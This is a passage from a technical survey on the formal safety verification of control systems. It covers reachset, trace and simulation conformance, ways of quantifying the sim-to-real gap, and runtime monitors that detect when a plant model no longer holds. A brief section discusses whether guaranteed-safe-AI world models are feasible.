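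Now suppose this is the model, and the real pendulum does jump from a to −a. The model is still reachset-conformant, since it allows both angles at both steps. A proof that the angle never exceeds a carries over, but a proof that the pendulum stays on the side where it started does not. Lützow and Althoff (2024) point out in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that, for a given sequence of commands, reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for safety to carry over.

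### Closeness in time and value

All three relations need a model that allows a range of behaviours. Many industrial models predict only one, which the hardware will never match exactly. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) therefore measures how far apart two systems get from the same starting conditions and inputs. Two runs are close with tolerances τ and ε if, for every moment in either run, the other run has a value within ε of the value at that moment, no more than τ earlier or later.

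The time tolerance τ is useful for delays, such as the 0.14-second delay on the brake test bench. If the commanded pressure jumps by 54 bar, a model without the delay can be wrong by 54 bar during those 0.14 seconds. With τ = 0.14 seconds, ε could be zero if the model is otherwise exact.

The proof then needs a matching margin. If the model of the example vehicle stays within 0.2 of the middle of the lane and ε is 0.05, the real vehicle stays within 0.25. For the real vehicle to meet a deadline, the model has to meet it at least τ early.

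This kind of closeness can miss errors in the order of events, because a signal that flickers several times within τ can match one that changes only once. The Skorokhod metric avoids this by stretching and compressing time without reordering events. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) proves that a wide class of claims about timing and order carries over under this metric. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) extends conformance to systems with random behaviour.

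To test whether a model is close enough to the hardware, Abbas and colleagues use an optimiser to search for a starting condition and an input that make the two differ too much. The search can show that the model and hardware do not conform, but it cannot prove that they do. Abbas and colleagues argue that testing the hardware directly against its specification is not enough, because specifications leave much of a complex system's behaviour undescribed, and hardware can behave wrongly in ways that nobody thought to rule out.

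### Finding the smallest uncertainty sets

To build a conformant model, engineers start with a nominal model derived from physics or separate data. They add uncertain terms to its starting state, commands, equations or sensor readings, then look for the smallest bounds on these terms that let the model account for every recording. Set-membership identification instead assumes a noise bound and narrows down the parameters.

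The example vehicle has a nominal model with a = 1, but the true value is 1.2. If the recordings cover offsets up to 0.3, the model's one-step error, 0.2x + w, can reach 0.16. Using that as the disturbance limit gives a bound on |x| of 0.16/0.5 = 0.32, and the proof correctly fails.

ConfID, the method of Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, finds the limits with a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Its main unknowns are d scaling factors, one for each uncertain term. The program makes the model's reachable sets as small as possible, provided that uncertain terms within their limits can explain every recording. The three relations differ only in what counts as an explanation:

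- For reachset conformance, each step of a run can have its own explanation.
- For trace conformance, a single explanation has to fit the whole run.
- For simulation conformance, the model restarts from the measured state at each step and has to explain the next state and the output together.

The linear program uses a linearised version of a nonlinear model, so ConfID adds enough uncertainty to the nonlinear model to compensate for the linearisation error. Without this correction, the simulation-conformant model of a simulated quadrotor reproduced only about 70 per cent of runs when disturbances were large. The correction made the reachable sets up to 1.3 times as wide.

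Reachset conformance can produce a model that attributes variation in the data to the wrong source. Suppose a parked vehicle has a sensor whose error changes at every step and can reach 0.05 in either direction. One model could include this changing error, while another could have a perfect sensor and an unknown starting offset of up to 0.05. Both have the same reachable set at every step, so reachset conformance does not favor the first. But the second model produces only constant readings, unlike any real recording. If a controller estimates speed from the difference between readings, the second model predicts a speed of zero, while the real readings can differ by 0.1 from one step to the next.

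Something similar happened in the experiments. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff identified each model from 200 simulated runs and tested it on 100 new ones, repeating this 50 times. The table gives the average percentage of new runs that each model covered, and the width of the quadrotor's reachable sets relative to the first row:

| Relation used for identification | Pendulum, outputs enclosed | Pendulum, traces reproduced | Pendulum, states too | Quadrotor, traces reproduced | Quadrotor, states too | Quadrotor, relative width |
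|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trace | 99 | 98 | 5 | 97 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Simulation | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 1.67 |

The reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the new traces, although their sets were almost the same size as those of the trace-conformant models. Trace conformance was also faster to compute. For 20-step runs of the quadrotor, it took about 5 seconds on average, compared with 98 for reachset conformance. In these examples, an engineer would gain almost nothing by choosing reachset conformance, the weaker relation.

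### How many recordings are enough?

With d scaling factors and n recordings, the average coverage is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

This result comes from scenario theory, which studies optimisation problems built from random samples. At most d of the recordings determine the optimal limits, and removing any of the others would leave those limits unchanged. A new run can fall outside the model only if it would be one of the determining runs when the limits are computed from all n + 1 runs. If the runs are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of that is at most d/(n + 1).

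As with conformal prediction, this is only an average. For a single set of recordings, the coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ C(n, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs from 0 to d − 1 and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i recordings from n. The pendulum has five scaling factors, two for the starting state and one each for the torque, the disturbance and the sensor noise. With d = 5 and n = 500, the formula gives the figure quoted in the first section, 95 per cent coverage with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. The average coverage is at least 99 per cent. To check the confidence formula, the team identified 2,400 pendulum models, each with a coverage level guaranteed at 99 per cent confidence. The formula allows about 24 of them to fall short, and 5 did.

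The strength of the guarantee depends as much on the number of scaling factors as on the number of recordings. For measured data from the KUKA KR300, a large industrial robot, using one factor for every uncertain term would have given a weak guarantee. Grouping the terms made seven factors enough for trace conformance. With 200 recordings, the bound on average coverage was about 97 per cent, and the model reproduced about 98 per cent of new traces.

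Each recording was a half-second window starting at a random point in one of 34 robot trajectories. The new test windows came from the same 34 trajectories, so the result doesn't show how well the model would cover a different trajectory. The guarantee applies to filtered measurements of the joint angles, not to the true angles.

### Conformant models of real robots

Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, tested how far a conformant model extends beyond its recordings. They had a three-joint robot strike a rigid board and modelled the robot as switching between free movement and contact. They chose reachset conformance because they considered the stronger relations harder to achieve on robots with arbitrary disturbances and sensor noise.

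The model was identified from ten recordings of impacts, five at 0.1 metres per second and five at 0.2. It enclosed all 15 recordings at three speeds in between, but not the impacts at 0.25 metres per second, which were hard enough to tilt the robot's mounting.

After the team added one recording at a speed of 0.25, the model also enclosed the other impacts at that speed. But its allowance for errors in the measured force grew from about ±154 newtons to ±240. An allowance that wide could easily make a proof fail if the safety limit were, for example, 300 newtons. In another test, the team added one recording from a larger robot to the original ten. The new model enclosed most of the larger robot's measurements, and the exceptions were position errors of less than 0.2 millimetres.

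*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) shows what can go wrong when engineers use a conformant model to design a new controller. The researchers recorded 33 minutes of movement on a six-joint robot arm and treated every sampling instant as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 cases per joint. These cases overlap heavily, so the scenario bound, which requires independent runs, doesn't apply to them.

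The team made six candidate models conform to these data, then used an optimiser to choose the controller settings that minimised the reachable tracking error. The models without communication delay led to such aggressive settings that the real arm became unstable, even though the delay was only about 4 milliseconds in each direction. For the first joint, the natural frequency, which sets how sharply the controller reacts, was 100 with the simplest model and 19 with the most detailed one.

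Liu and colleagues explain that reachset conformance does not carry stability over from the model to the hardware. The recordings also came from a gentler controller, so they contained little of the behaviour that made the arm unstable. Their remedy is to run the arm with each new controller, add the recordings to the data and repeat the design until the model encloses all the new recordings. They acknowledge that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the arm and its operator.

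### When the hardware changes

The brake test bench gave a milder example. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues identified a reachset-conformant model from six of their eight brake tests, and it enclosed the other two. They then doubled a gain in the pressure controller. The old model did not enclose part of the faster pressure rise, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the run.

The paper updates the uncertainty sets with one recording from the modified brake and leaves the nominal equations unchanged. A forgetting factor between 0 and 1 limits how far the old sets may shrink, and it was set to 0.99 because there was so little new data. The new sets enclose the recording, but this doesn't test them because the program required it. If there are no recordings after a change, the paper recommends enlarging the sets by a margin based on engineering judgement, and notes that this gives no statistical guarantee.

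The original brake model has little statistical support either. With six scaling factors and six recordings, the guaranteed average coverage is 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. Even that figure is too high, because the team also used the same six recordings to fit the nominal parameters. A 95 per cent guarantee would require at least 119 recordings, plus separate data for fitting the nominal model.

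### Combining models of separate parts

Different teams build and test the parts of a large system. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that if each part's model is reachset conformant to that part, the combined model is reachset conformant to the whole system, whether engineers connect the parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The feedback result requires that the input at each step depend only on earlier outputs.

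If each part has its own n recordings, the coverage bound for the whole system is 1 − d/(n + 1), where d is the total number of scaling factors across all parts. This follows from adding the chances that each part's model fails to cover a run.

The team demonstrated this by connecting a neural network model of the hydraulic unit to a physical model of the friction between pad and disk. The combined model's sets contained the measured braking torque, but they were wider than the sets the friction model produced from measured pressures. With 21 scaling factors and 8 recordings, the lower bound on the combined model's coverage is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing average coverage of 95 per cent would take 419 recordings of each part.

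The recordings of each part also have to resemble what that part will experience in the complete system. This is hard to arrange if a supplier tests a hydraulic unit before anyone has designed the car's controller.

A reachset-conformant model can still mispredict the real system under feedback. Suppose a model's first output y₁ is either −a or a, and its second is y₂ = y₁ + u, where u is the command. The real system instead follows y₂ = −y₁ + u. For any fixed command, both have the same reachable sets, so the model is reachset-conformant. With the controller u = −y₁, however, y₂ is always 0 in the model but −2a or 2a in the real system. A safety proof that follows each run of the model through the loop would therefore be wrong about the hardware.

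The theorem is still correct, because its proof feeds the whole set of outputs into the controller without tracking which output led to which command. The model's possible values of y₂ are then −2a, 0 and 2a, which include the real ones. But losing this link makes the sets much larger. For the example vehicle, the result is the loose interval bounds from the first section, and the safety proof fails.

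Many closed-loop tools get tight bounds by tracking how commands depend on states. To use them safely, an engineer needs trace conformance, which means the model can reproduce each real trace under the same commands. The controller then computes the same commands from the model's trace as from the real one, so the model's closed loop includes every run of the real system. Alternatively, the engineer can record the controller and plant together as one system, but then a new controller requires new recordings.

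### What finite data cannot establish

The exact relations must hold for every possible run, which no finite set of recordings can prove. Lützow and Althoff state that engineers can check reachset conformance for the recorded samples but cannot prove it in general. The scenario bound makes a weaker claim, which covers most runs from the same distribution as the recordings.

The choice of recordings can also hide an error. Suppose the engineer with the faulty vehicle records only single steps that start within 0.1 of the middle of the lane. The largest possible error is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.12, so the bound on |x| is 0.24 and the proof succeeds. More recordings of the same kind would raise the coverage and the confidence, but the vehicle would still leave the safe region at step 7 in a steady wind. Engineers can design more demanding tests, but the coverage then applies to runs sampled in the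 same way as those tests, not to everyday operation.

Over-approximation is safe in a safety proof, where a set that is too large at worst makes the proof fail. But it can cause an error in a conformance check, where such a set may enclose a recording that the model cannot produce. If the engineer later verifies safety with a more precise tool, the smaller sets may leave that recording out. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification tool to be at least as conservative as the one used for the conformance check.

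### Can anyone model an open environment?

The plants discussed so far are machines that engineers can test repeatedly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a similar approach for advanced AI systems. A verifier would prove that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The model could include uncertainty, so it would not have to predict everything exactly, and a system with a narrow task would need a model of only part of the world.

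Andrew Dickson disputes this in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that the most serious threats from AI involve things like human biology and behaviour, for which we have neither complete rules nor enough data about the starting conditions. In his view, the best we can expect is guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

A world model must be conformant, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and narrow enough for a proof to succeed. It doesn't have to be exact. Evidence for such a model comes from many comparable runs under the conditions in which the system will be used. Engineers can collect these runs for a brake or a robot arm, although the published brake study had only eight. For an AI system that acts among people who adapt to it, there may be no fixed distribution to sample from. The existing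 results therefore support conformant models for narrow, repeatable tasks, but provide almost no evidence that anyone can build one for an open environment.

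## How is the gap between a simulator and reality measured?

Engineers measure the gap by giving the simulator and the hardware the same command in the same state and comparing where each ends up. After many trials they can bound the difference, and a safety proof can then treat that difference as a disturbance. The bound covers only the two systems they compared, and in several papers on the sim-to-real gap neither is hardware.

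### Two gaps with one name

A proof usually starts from a few simple equations. A detailed simulator such as Gazebo or PyBullet adds effects like friction, inertia and contact, but still differs from the hardware. Authors use "sim-to-real gap" for the gap between the equations and the simulator, the gap between the simulator and the hardware, or both together.

Suppose the example vehicle's equations use a = 1, a detailed simulator uses a = 1.1 and the real vehicle has a = 1.2. While |x| is at most 0.3, the equations differ from the simulator by at most 0.03 per step, and the simulator differs from the vehicle by at most the same amount. An engineer who measures only the first gap adds 0.03 to the pushes of 0.1 and gets a bound of 0.13/0.5 = 0.26. The proof succeeds and holds for the simulator, but the real vehicle can still leave the lane. Adding both gaps gives a bound of 0.16/0.5 = 0.32,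 and the proof correctly fails.

### Comparing equations with hardware

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames compare simple equations directly with hardware, so their bound covers both gaps at once. The equations describe a unicycle, which moves in the direction it faces and can turn. The method has four steps:

1. Drive the robot to a random position, give it a random command and record its state one model step later.
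2. Compute the unicycle's prediction for the same state and command, and measure how far it is from the recorded state.
3. Repeat this N times and call the largest discrepancy Λ.
4. Add a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step of the unicycle model, then test the controller on this enlarged model in random obstacle courses.

Because Λ is the only unknown, the scenario bound gives confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that a new trial has a discrepancy of at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε.

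| | Robotarium | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Matched trials on hardware | 600 | 100 |
| Coverage of Λ per step, at 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Length of a model step | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Obstacles in each course | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Simulated success rate, at 95% confidence | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Successful hardware runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

The simulated success rates come from 300 runs for each robot. On the Robotarium, Λ was 0.198, and a larger set of 2,400 trials confirmed that this was high enough for 99.5 per cent coverage. Λ combines distances in metres with angles in radians. The robot travels less than 7 millimetres per step, so most of the discrepancy is presumably in its heading, but the enlarged model also disturbs its position.

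The coverage applies to a single step, but a simulated run could last 200 steps. If the steps were independent, the discrepancy would stay within Λ throughout only 37 per cent of 200-step runs for the Robotarium and 0.2 per cent for the quadruped. The matched trials also used random commands, and a controller may choose quite different ones.

Random disturbances, like Gaussian process models, can hide an error that repeats. The faulty vehicle with a = 1.2 differs from the model by at most 0.16 in one step, including the pushes. If the simulation draws a new disturbance uniformly between −0.16 and 0.16 at each step, fewer than 4 in 1,000 runs of 200 steps leave the lane, so the controller meets a 99 per cent target. But in a steady wind the real vehicle leaves the lane at step 7, because its error always pushes the same way. Attempting a worst-case proof with the same bound would have revealed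 this possible failure.

The team also tested at least ten controllers for each robot before choosing one that passed. Each test has up to a 5 per cent risk of passing an inadequate controller, so the risk across all the tests can be considerably higher. A further 20,000 simulated runs supported the final choices.

### Comparing a simulator with hardware

*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compares a quadruped robot with its simulator by their scores instead of their states. The score is positive if the robot does not overshoot its target speed by too much in the first half second and then stays close to it for another second.

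A search algorithm looked for the target speed with the worst simulated score and the target speed at which the simulated and real scores differed most. Subtracting that difference from the worst simulated score gives a lower bound on the robot's expected score.

The worst simulated score was 0.014, which is a pass. The largest difference measured in the laboratory was 0.105, so the lower bound was −0.091. A negative bound means that failure can't be ruled out from the simulations, and the robot did fail when walking forwards at top speed, with a score of −0.045. Akella and colleagues think the battery was losing voltage, which weakened the motors.

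Grass and lightly sanded ground gave almost the same result. The largest difference rose to 0.127 on a stone ramp of about 4 degrees, where the robot had to walk backwards. A bound measured in the laboratory would therefore have been too small for the ramp. That bound also applies only to this score, so it would not have covered a different specification, such as avoiding obstacles. The guarantee assumes a norm bound that measurements cannot confirm, like the one in Gaussian process proofs.

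### Simulation-gap functions

A single number like Λ has to cover the worst state and command, so it is too large for most others. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace it with a simulation-gap function γ(x, u), which bounds the discrepancy separately for each state x and command u. Their gap is between equations and a detailed simulator. They compute it as follows:

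1. Choose grid points so that every state is within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each grid point, run the equations and the simulator for one step with every allowed command, and record the differences.
3. Choose a form for γ, such as a quadratic with unknown coefficients. A convex program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably, then finds coefficients that make the largest value of γ as small as possible while keeping γ above every recorded difference.
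4. Add L·ε to cover the states between grid points, where L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the discrepancy and of γ.

Sangeerth and colleagues say the result has "100% correctness guarantees". But they estimate L from samples, so the estimate may be too low. They also assume that the simulator is deterministic and close to reality.

One test of the method used a pendulum that had to keep its angle between 0 and 0.2 radians and its angular velocity within 0.5 radians per second. In PyBullet, the pendulum left this safe set under a controller designed from the equations alone and stayed inside it under one designed with the gap function, but the two runs started from different states. Adding the gap function shrank the set of starting states classified as safe. Either controller would have kept the pendulum safe from a starting state in both the original and the smaller set, so the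 main benefit was knowing which starting states to avoid.

In the other test, a TurtleBot in Gazebo had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It hit them when its controller was designed from the equations alone, but not when the controller was designed using the gap function.

The published bounds are too large to guarantee these successes in the worst case. Inside the safe set, the pendulum's angle can change by at most 0.0025 radians in a 0.005-second step, but the bound allows an angle error of nearly 0.005 radians even with the finest grid. If that error had the same sign at every step, it would carry the pendulum out of the safe set in about half a second, whatever the motor did. The TurtleBot travels at most 1 centimetre per step, but its bound allows a position error of about 6 centimetres.

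Most of the pendulum's bound comes from the Lipschitz correction rather than from measured differences. A finer grid would reduce the correction, but with two state variables, halving ε takes four times as many grid points.

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network for γ, so an engineer does not have to guess its form. In the paper's example, a wheeled robot that can move sideways avoided an obstacle in Gazebo only when its controller took the gap into account. Data collection and training took about a day and a half. The Lipschitz correction was still about 0.2 metres per step, while the robot can move at most 0.3 metres per step along each axis. The paper leaves hardware tests to future work.

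### When the simulator is noisy

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) returned to the TurtleBot. They ran the controller based on the deterministic gap 1,000 times from the same start in a noisy Gazebo simulation, and it collided in 44 runs. They then designed a controller with a gap function for noisy simulators. This controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from that start.

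The new function bounds the difference between the equations' prediction and the simulator's mean next state. To estimate the mean, the team ran the simulator 1,000 times for each grid point and command. They used Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error in this estimate. The probability that the average of N runs is off by more than δ is at most M/(δ²N), where M is a bound on the variance.

A bound on the mean does not limit individual runs. Suppose gusts knock the example vehicle 0.4 left or right with equal probability. The mean discrepancy is zero, but every run leaves the lane. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and claim only that the average path is safe. A bound on the mean does not always guarantee even that, because the effects of heading errors on position do not cancel out. If noise turns half of the robots 90 degrees left and the other half 90 degrees right,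 their average heading is straight ahead, but their average forward progress is zero.

The published probability of 95.95 per cent for the TurtleBot's bound doesn't match the paper's other numbers. For each position coordinate, the variance bound is M = 0.007, with δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000, so Chebyshev's inequality gives a failure probability of 0.07, not the published 0.0028. Recalculating all the terms with the published variance bounds lowers the guarantee to about 57 per cent. A misprint in M could explain the discrepancy, since M = 0.00028 would give 0.0028.

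More seriously, Chebyshev's inequality applies to only one state and command at a time. Covering the TurtleBot's state space at the stated spacing gives more than two billion combinations, and the proof requires the bound to hold for all of them at once. The bound is even looser than before, at about 11 centimetres per step. The 1,000 runs without a collision are good evidence about one starting state in one simulator, but the theorem adds little to that evidence.

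### When deployment differs from testing

A conformal guarantee based on simulator recordings may fail on hardware, because real runs follow a different distribution. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) corrects for this by assuming that the two distributions differ by at most τ.

One way to measure the gap is the total variation distance τ between the distributions of simulated and real runs, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. If τ is 0.15, a tube that contains 95 per cent of simulated runs contains at least 80 per cent of real runs. To guarantee coverage of 1 − ε on the real system, an engineer therefore has to calibrate the tube for roughly 1 − ε + τ in the simulator. This is impossible if ε is no larger than τ, so when τ is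 0.05, no amount of simulation can guarantee 95 per cent coverage.

The table gives the percentage of runs on the shifted system whose prediction errors stayed within the calibrated threshold:

| System | Assumed limit on shift | Required | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80 | 70.9 | 88.6 |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70 | 49.6 | 80.5 |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77 | 55.7 | 95.9 |

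Without the correction, the quadcopter's tubes still contained every test run, because other steps in the calculation had made them loose. The oscillator's uncorrected tube contained only 56.5 per cent of runs.

The "real" systems in these tests were the same simulations with stronger noise, and Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 runs to check the size of the shift. An engineer with that many hardware runs would not need the simulator, because 14 are enough to calibrate a tube with 80 per cent coverage at 95 per cent confidence without assuming anything about the shift. The correction is therefore useful mainly when an engineer can justify a limit on the shift without many hardware runs.

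*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) also assumes a known limit on the shift. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same assumption when it discusses the sim-to-real gap.

### Combining many simulations with a few hardware runs

Engineers can avoid assuming a limit on the gap by running some of the same tests on both the simulator and the hardware. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this to estimate how well a robot arm picks up and places objects. They give each attempt a score from 0 to 1 and estimate the average real score as

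average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired tests.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of tests, provided the test conditions are drawn at random from the conditions of interest.

One experiment used 60 paired tests and 700 extra simulations. Each paired test was the average of five attempts with one object, so the 60 tests took 300 robot runs. The 90 per cent confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the hardware tests alone. By the paper's estimate, matching the narrower interval without the simulator would have taken over 25 per cent more hardware tests.

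The simulator helps more when it predicts individual results better. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, their difference varies less than the real score only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. The correlation was 0.72 in the experiment with 60 paired tests and 700 simulations. With a second controller and a correlation of 0.59, the method saved over 20 per cent of hardware tests. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. Extra simulations eventually stop helping because the number of paired tests limits how precisely the correction is known.

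Other recent work develops the same idea:

- *Sim2Val* (2025) uses paired simulations to reduce the variance of estimates for self-driving cars and quadrupeds. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals based on this approach could become less reliable as they added simulations.
- *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to make use of simulated and real data that are not paired.
- *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) rebuilds real scenes in a simulator and combines the results with paired hardware tests.
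- *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) reports intervals about 52 per cent narrower on average than those of nine other methods. Some of the robot data came without a matching simulator, so the comparison used synthetic simulator results for them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much an actual simulator would help.

These methods estimate average performance but help much less with rare failures. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the probability that a run is safe in the simulator but fails on hardware. If 60 paired tests include no such case, that probability could still be as high as 4.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Sixty safe hardware runs put the same limit on the real failure rate without any simulator. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 paired tests with no such case, however many simulations the engineer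 adds.

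## How can a running system tell that its plant model no longer holds?

A running system can use a model monitor, a program that compares each measured movement of the plant with the movements the plant model allows. If the plant does something the model rules out, the safety proof no longer covers it.

For the example vehicle, the model assumes a = 1 and allows pushes of up to 0.1 in either direction. The monitor computes each push from two successive measurements, w = x(k+1) − x(k) − u(k), and raises an alarm if its size exceeds 0.1. If the vehicle actually has a = 1.2 and the wind pushes it steadily by 0.1, the computed push is 0.1 at step 1 and 0.12 at step 2. The alarm therefore comes at step 2, when the offset is 0.17, five steps before the vehicle leaves the lane. Until the alarm, the offset is guaranteed to stay within 0.2 whatever the true value of a, because the proof covers every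 step whose computed push is within the limit.

Checking only the safety limit would not be enough, because a car that has reached the limit may be unable to recover.

### Deriving the check for a simple car

ModelPlex is a method that derives such checks from a safety proof, along with a proof that the checks are correct. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend it to imperfect sensors and actuators. Prebet and colleagues illustrate the basic method with the velocity-controlled car described earlier, whose position p must stay positive. One cycle of the model has two parts:

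1. The controller picks any velocity v for which p + T·v > 0 and resets a clock t to zero.
2. The car moves with p′ = v for some time t of at most T, the longest gap between two commands.

The monitor has to decide whether any run of this cycle leads from the old position p to the new measurements p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺. The equation p′ = v has the solution p + v·t, so such a run exists exactly when both of these hold:

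- Controller check: p + T·v⁺ > 0
- Plant check: 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and p⁺ = p + v⁺·t⁺

Together they keep the car safe, because p⁺ must lie between p and p + T·v⁺, which are both positive.

With T = 0.5 and p = 2, for example, the controller may choose any velocity above −4. If it chooses −3, the car should be at position 0.5 after half a second. A measured position of 0.3 fails the plant check, although the car has not yet hit anything.

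The central theorem of ModelPlex generalises this argument. Let J be an invariant from the safety proof, meaning that J implies safety and every cycle of the model that starts in J ends in J. If J holds at one measurement and the next measurement passes the check, J holds at that next measurement too. The controller can be an unverified neural network, because the theorem depends only on what the controller did.

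The controller check runs before a command reaches the motors, so a simple backup controller can replace a bad command in time. The plant check can only examine movement that has already happened. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a backup controller would have preserved J, provided it had taken over at the last measurement that passed the check and the plant had followed the model from then on. Their theorem does not cover the state the plant is in when the alarm goes off.

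Many nonlinear equations have no solution formula like p + v·t. For these, the monitor checks only that the motion stays within the bounds used in the safety proof, so it tolerates deviations that don't affect safety. In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues had to relax the plant check because the simulator diverged from their model.

### Allowing for actuator and sensor errors

No real car would satisfy p⁺ = p + v⁺·t⁺ exactly. Suppose its true velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.5. The monitor then checks whether any velocity in that range explains the movement, which gives

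|p⁺ − p − v⁺·t⁺| ≤ 0.5·t⁺.

In the example, positions from 0.25 to 0.75 now pass, including 0.3. But the controller check becomes stricter, p + T·(v⁺ − 0.5) > 0, and the controller may choose only velocities above −3.5.

The monitor handles sensor errors similarly. If each reading can be off by up to Δ, the monitor checks whether some true position within Δ of the first reading could lead to one within Δ of the second. The change between readings can therefore differ from the predicted change by up to 2Δ. The controller must also be safe for every true position within Δ of its reading.

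A monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed to within 0.1, and the model assumes that speed is constant. Readings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 pass the check because consecutive readings may differ by up to 0.2. But no constant speed fits all four, since the first reading allows at most 0.6 and the last requires at least 0.7. A second version of the monitor tracks the range of speeds that fit every reading so far, and would raise an alarm at the fourth.

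These theorems assume that the sensor error never exceeds Δ, and the monitor may not detect when it does. Suppose the example vehicle has a = 1 and its sensor always reads 0.15 too high. The error is the same in both readings, so it cancels out of the computed push and every check passes. The readings stay within 0.2, but the vehicle can be as far as 0.35 from the middle of the lane.

Software between the sensor and the monitor can also hide faults. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that calculates distance travelled from GPS readings. If the line breaks disappear from its input, one version of the program reads only the first point and returns a wrong distance without raising an alarm.

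### Monitoring a random or learned model

A probabilistic proof also relies on assumptions about how often each disturbance occurs. Suppose the model treats pushes to the left and right as equally likely and independent. A steady crosswind of 0.05 stays within the limit of 0.1 but violates this assumption, and the monitor needs several steps to detect the violation.

One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets against the model. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each push to the right, halves it after each push to the left, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. In a steady wind to the right, that takes 8 steps. If the model is correct, the stake does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent over the whole run, however long it lasts. Repeating an ordinary 5 per cent test at every step would not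 give this guarantee.

A model learned from data is almost never exactly right, so a test of that one model would nearly always raise an alarm eventually. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore test a set of models in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026). A bet is fair only if the stake does not grow on average under any model in the set. Suppose the probability of a push to the right can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The bet above then pays 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 on average in the worst case, so the monitor must divide both payoffs by 1.1. In a steady wind to the right, this delays the alarm from 8 steps to 10.

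Because no one knows in advance how the model is wrong, the monitor can divide its stake among several betting rules. With one rule for each wind direction, the alarm takes 12 steps. Kurečka and colleagues use 300 rules. They prove that, in theory, a full mixture of such rules falls only slightly behind the best single rule. They also prove that for any monitor with a limit on false alarms, some betting monitor with the same limit never raises its alarm later.

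The detection delay depends heavily on what the monitor bets on. In one simulated example, a robot moves along a line of 13 cells, and the set of models allows each move to succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind raises this probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. The robot tries to go left 90 per cent of the time.

| What the monitor bets on | Average steps to alarm |
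|---|---|
| True probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| Position before and after each move | 350 |
| How likely the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| Each transition separately | 2,100 |

The last monitor has to detect the wind separately in every cell. The third monitor can miss the wind entirely, because if the robot tries to go left and right equally often, the errors for the two directions cancel out and 75 per cent of all moves succeed, as the model predicts.

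Kurečka and colleagues also ran 925 test cases, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In every case where the set of models was correct, the monitors raised false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. The new method missed 5.0 per cent of the runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm, while two earlier approaches missed 15.8 and 21.5 per cent. In roughly a tenth of the runs with a wrong model, even the monitor given the true probabilities raised no alarm.

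All these tests used finite models. The interval Markov models that engineers build for physical plants have the same form, so the method should work for them too, but the study did not include a physical plant.

### Combining monitors of separate assumptions

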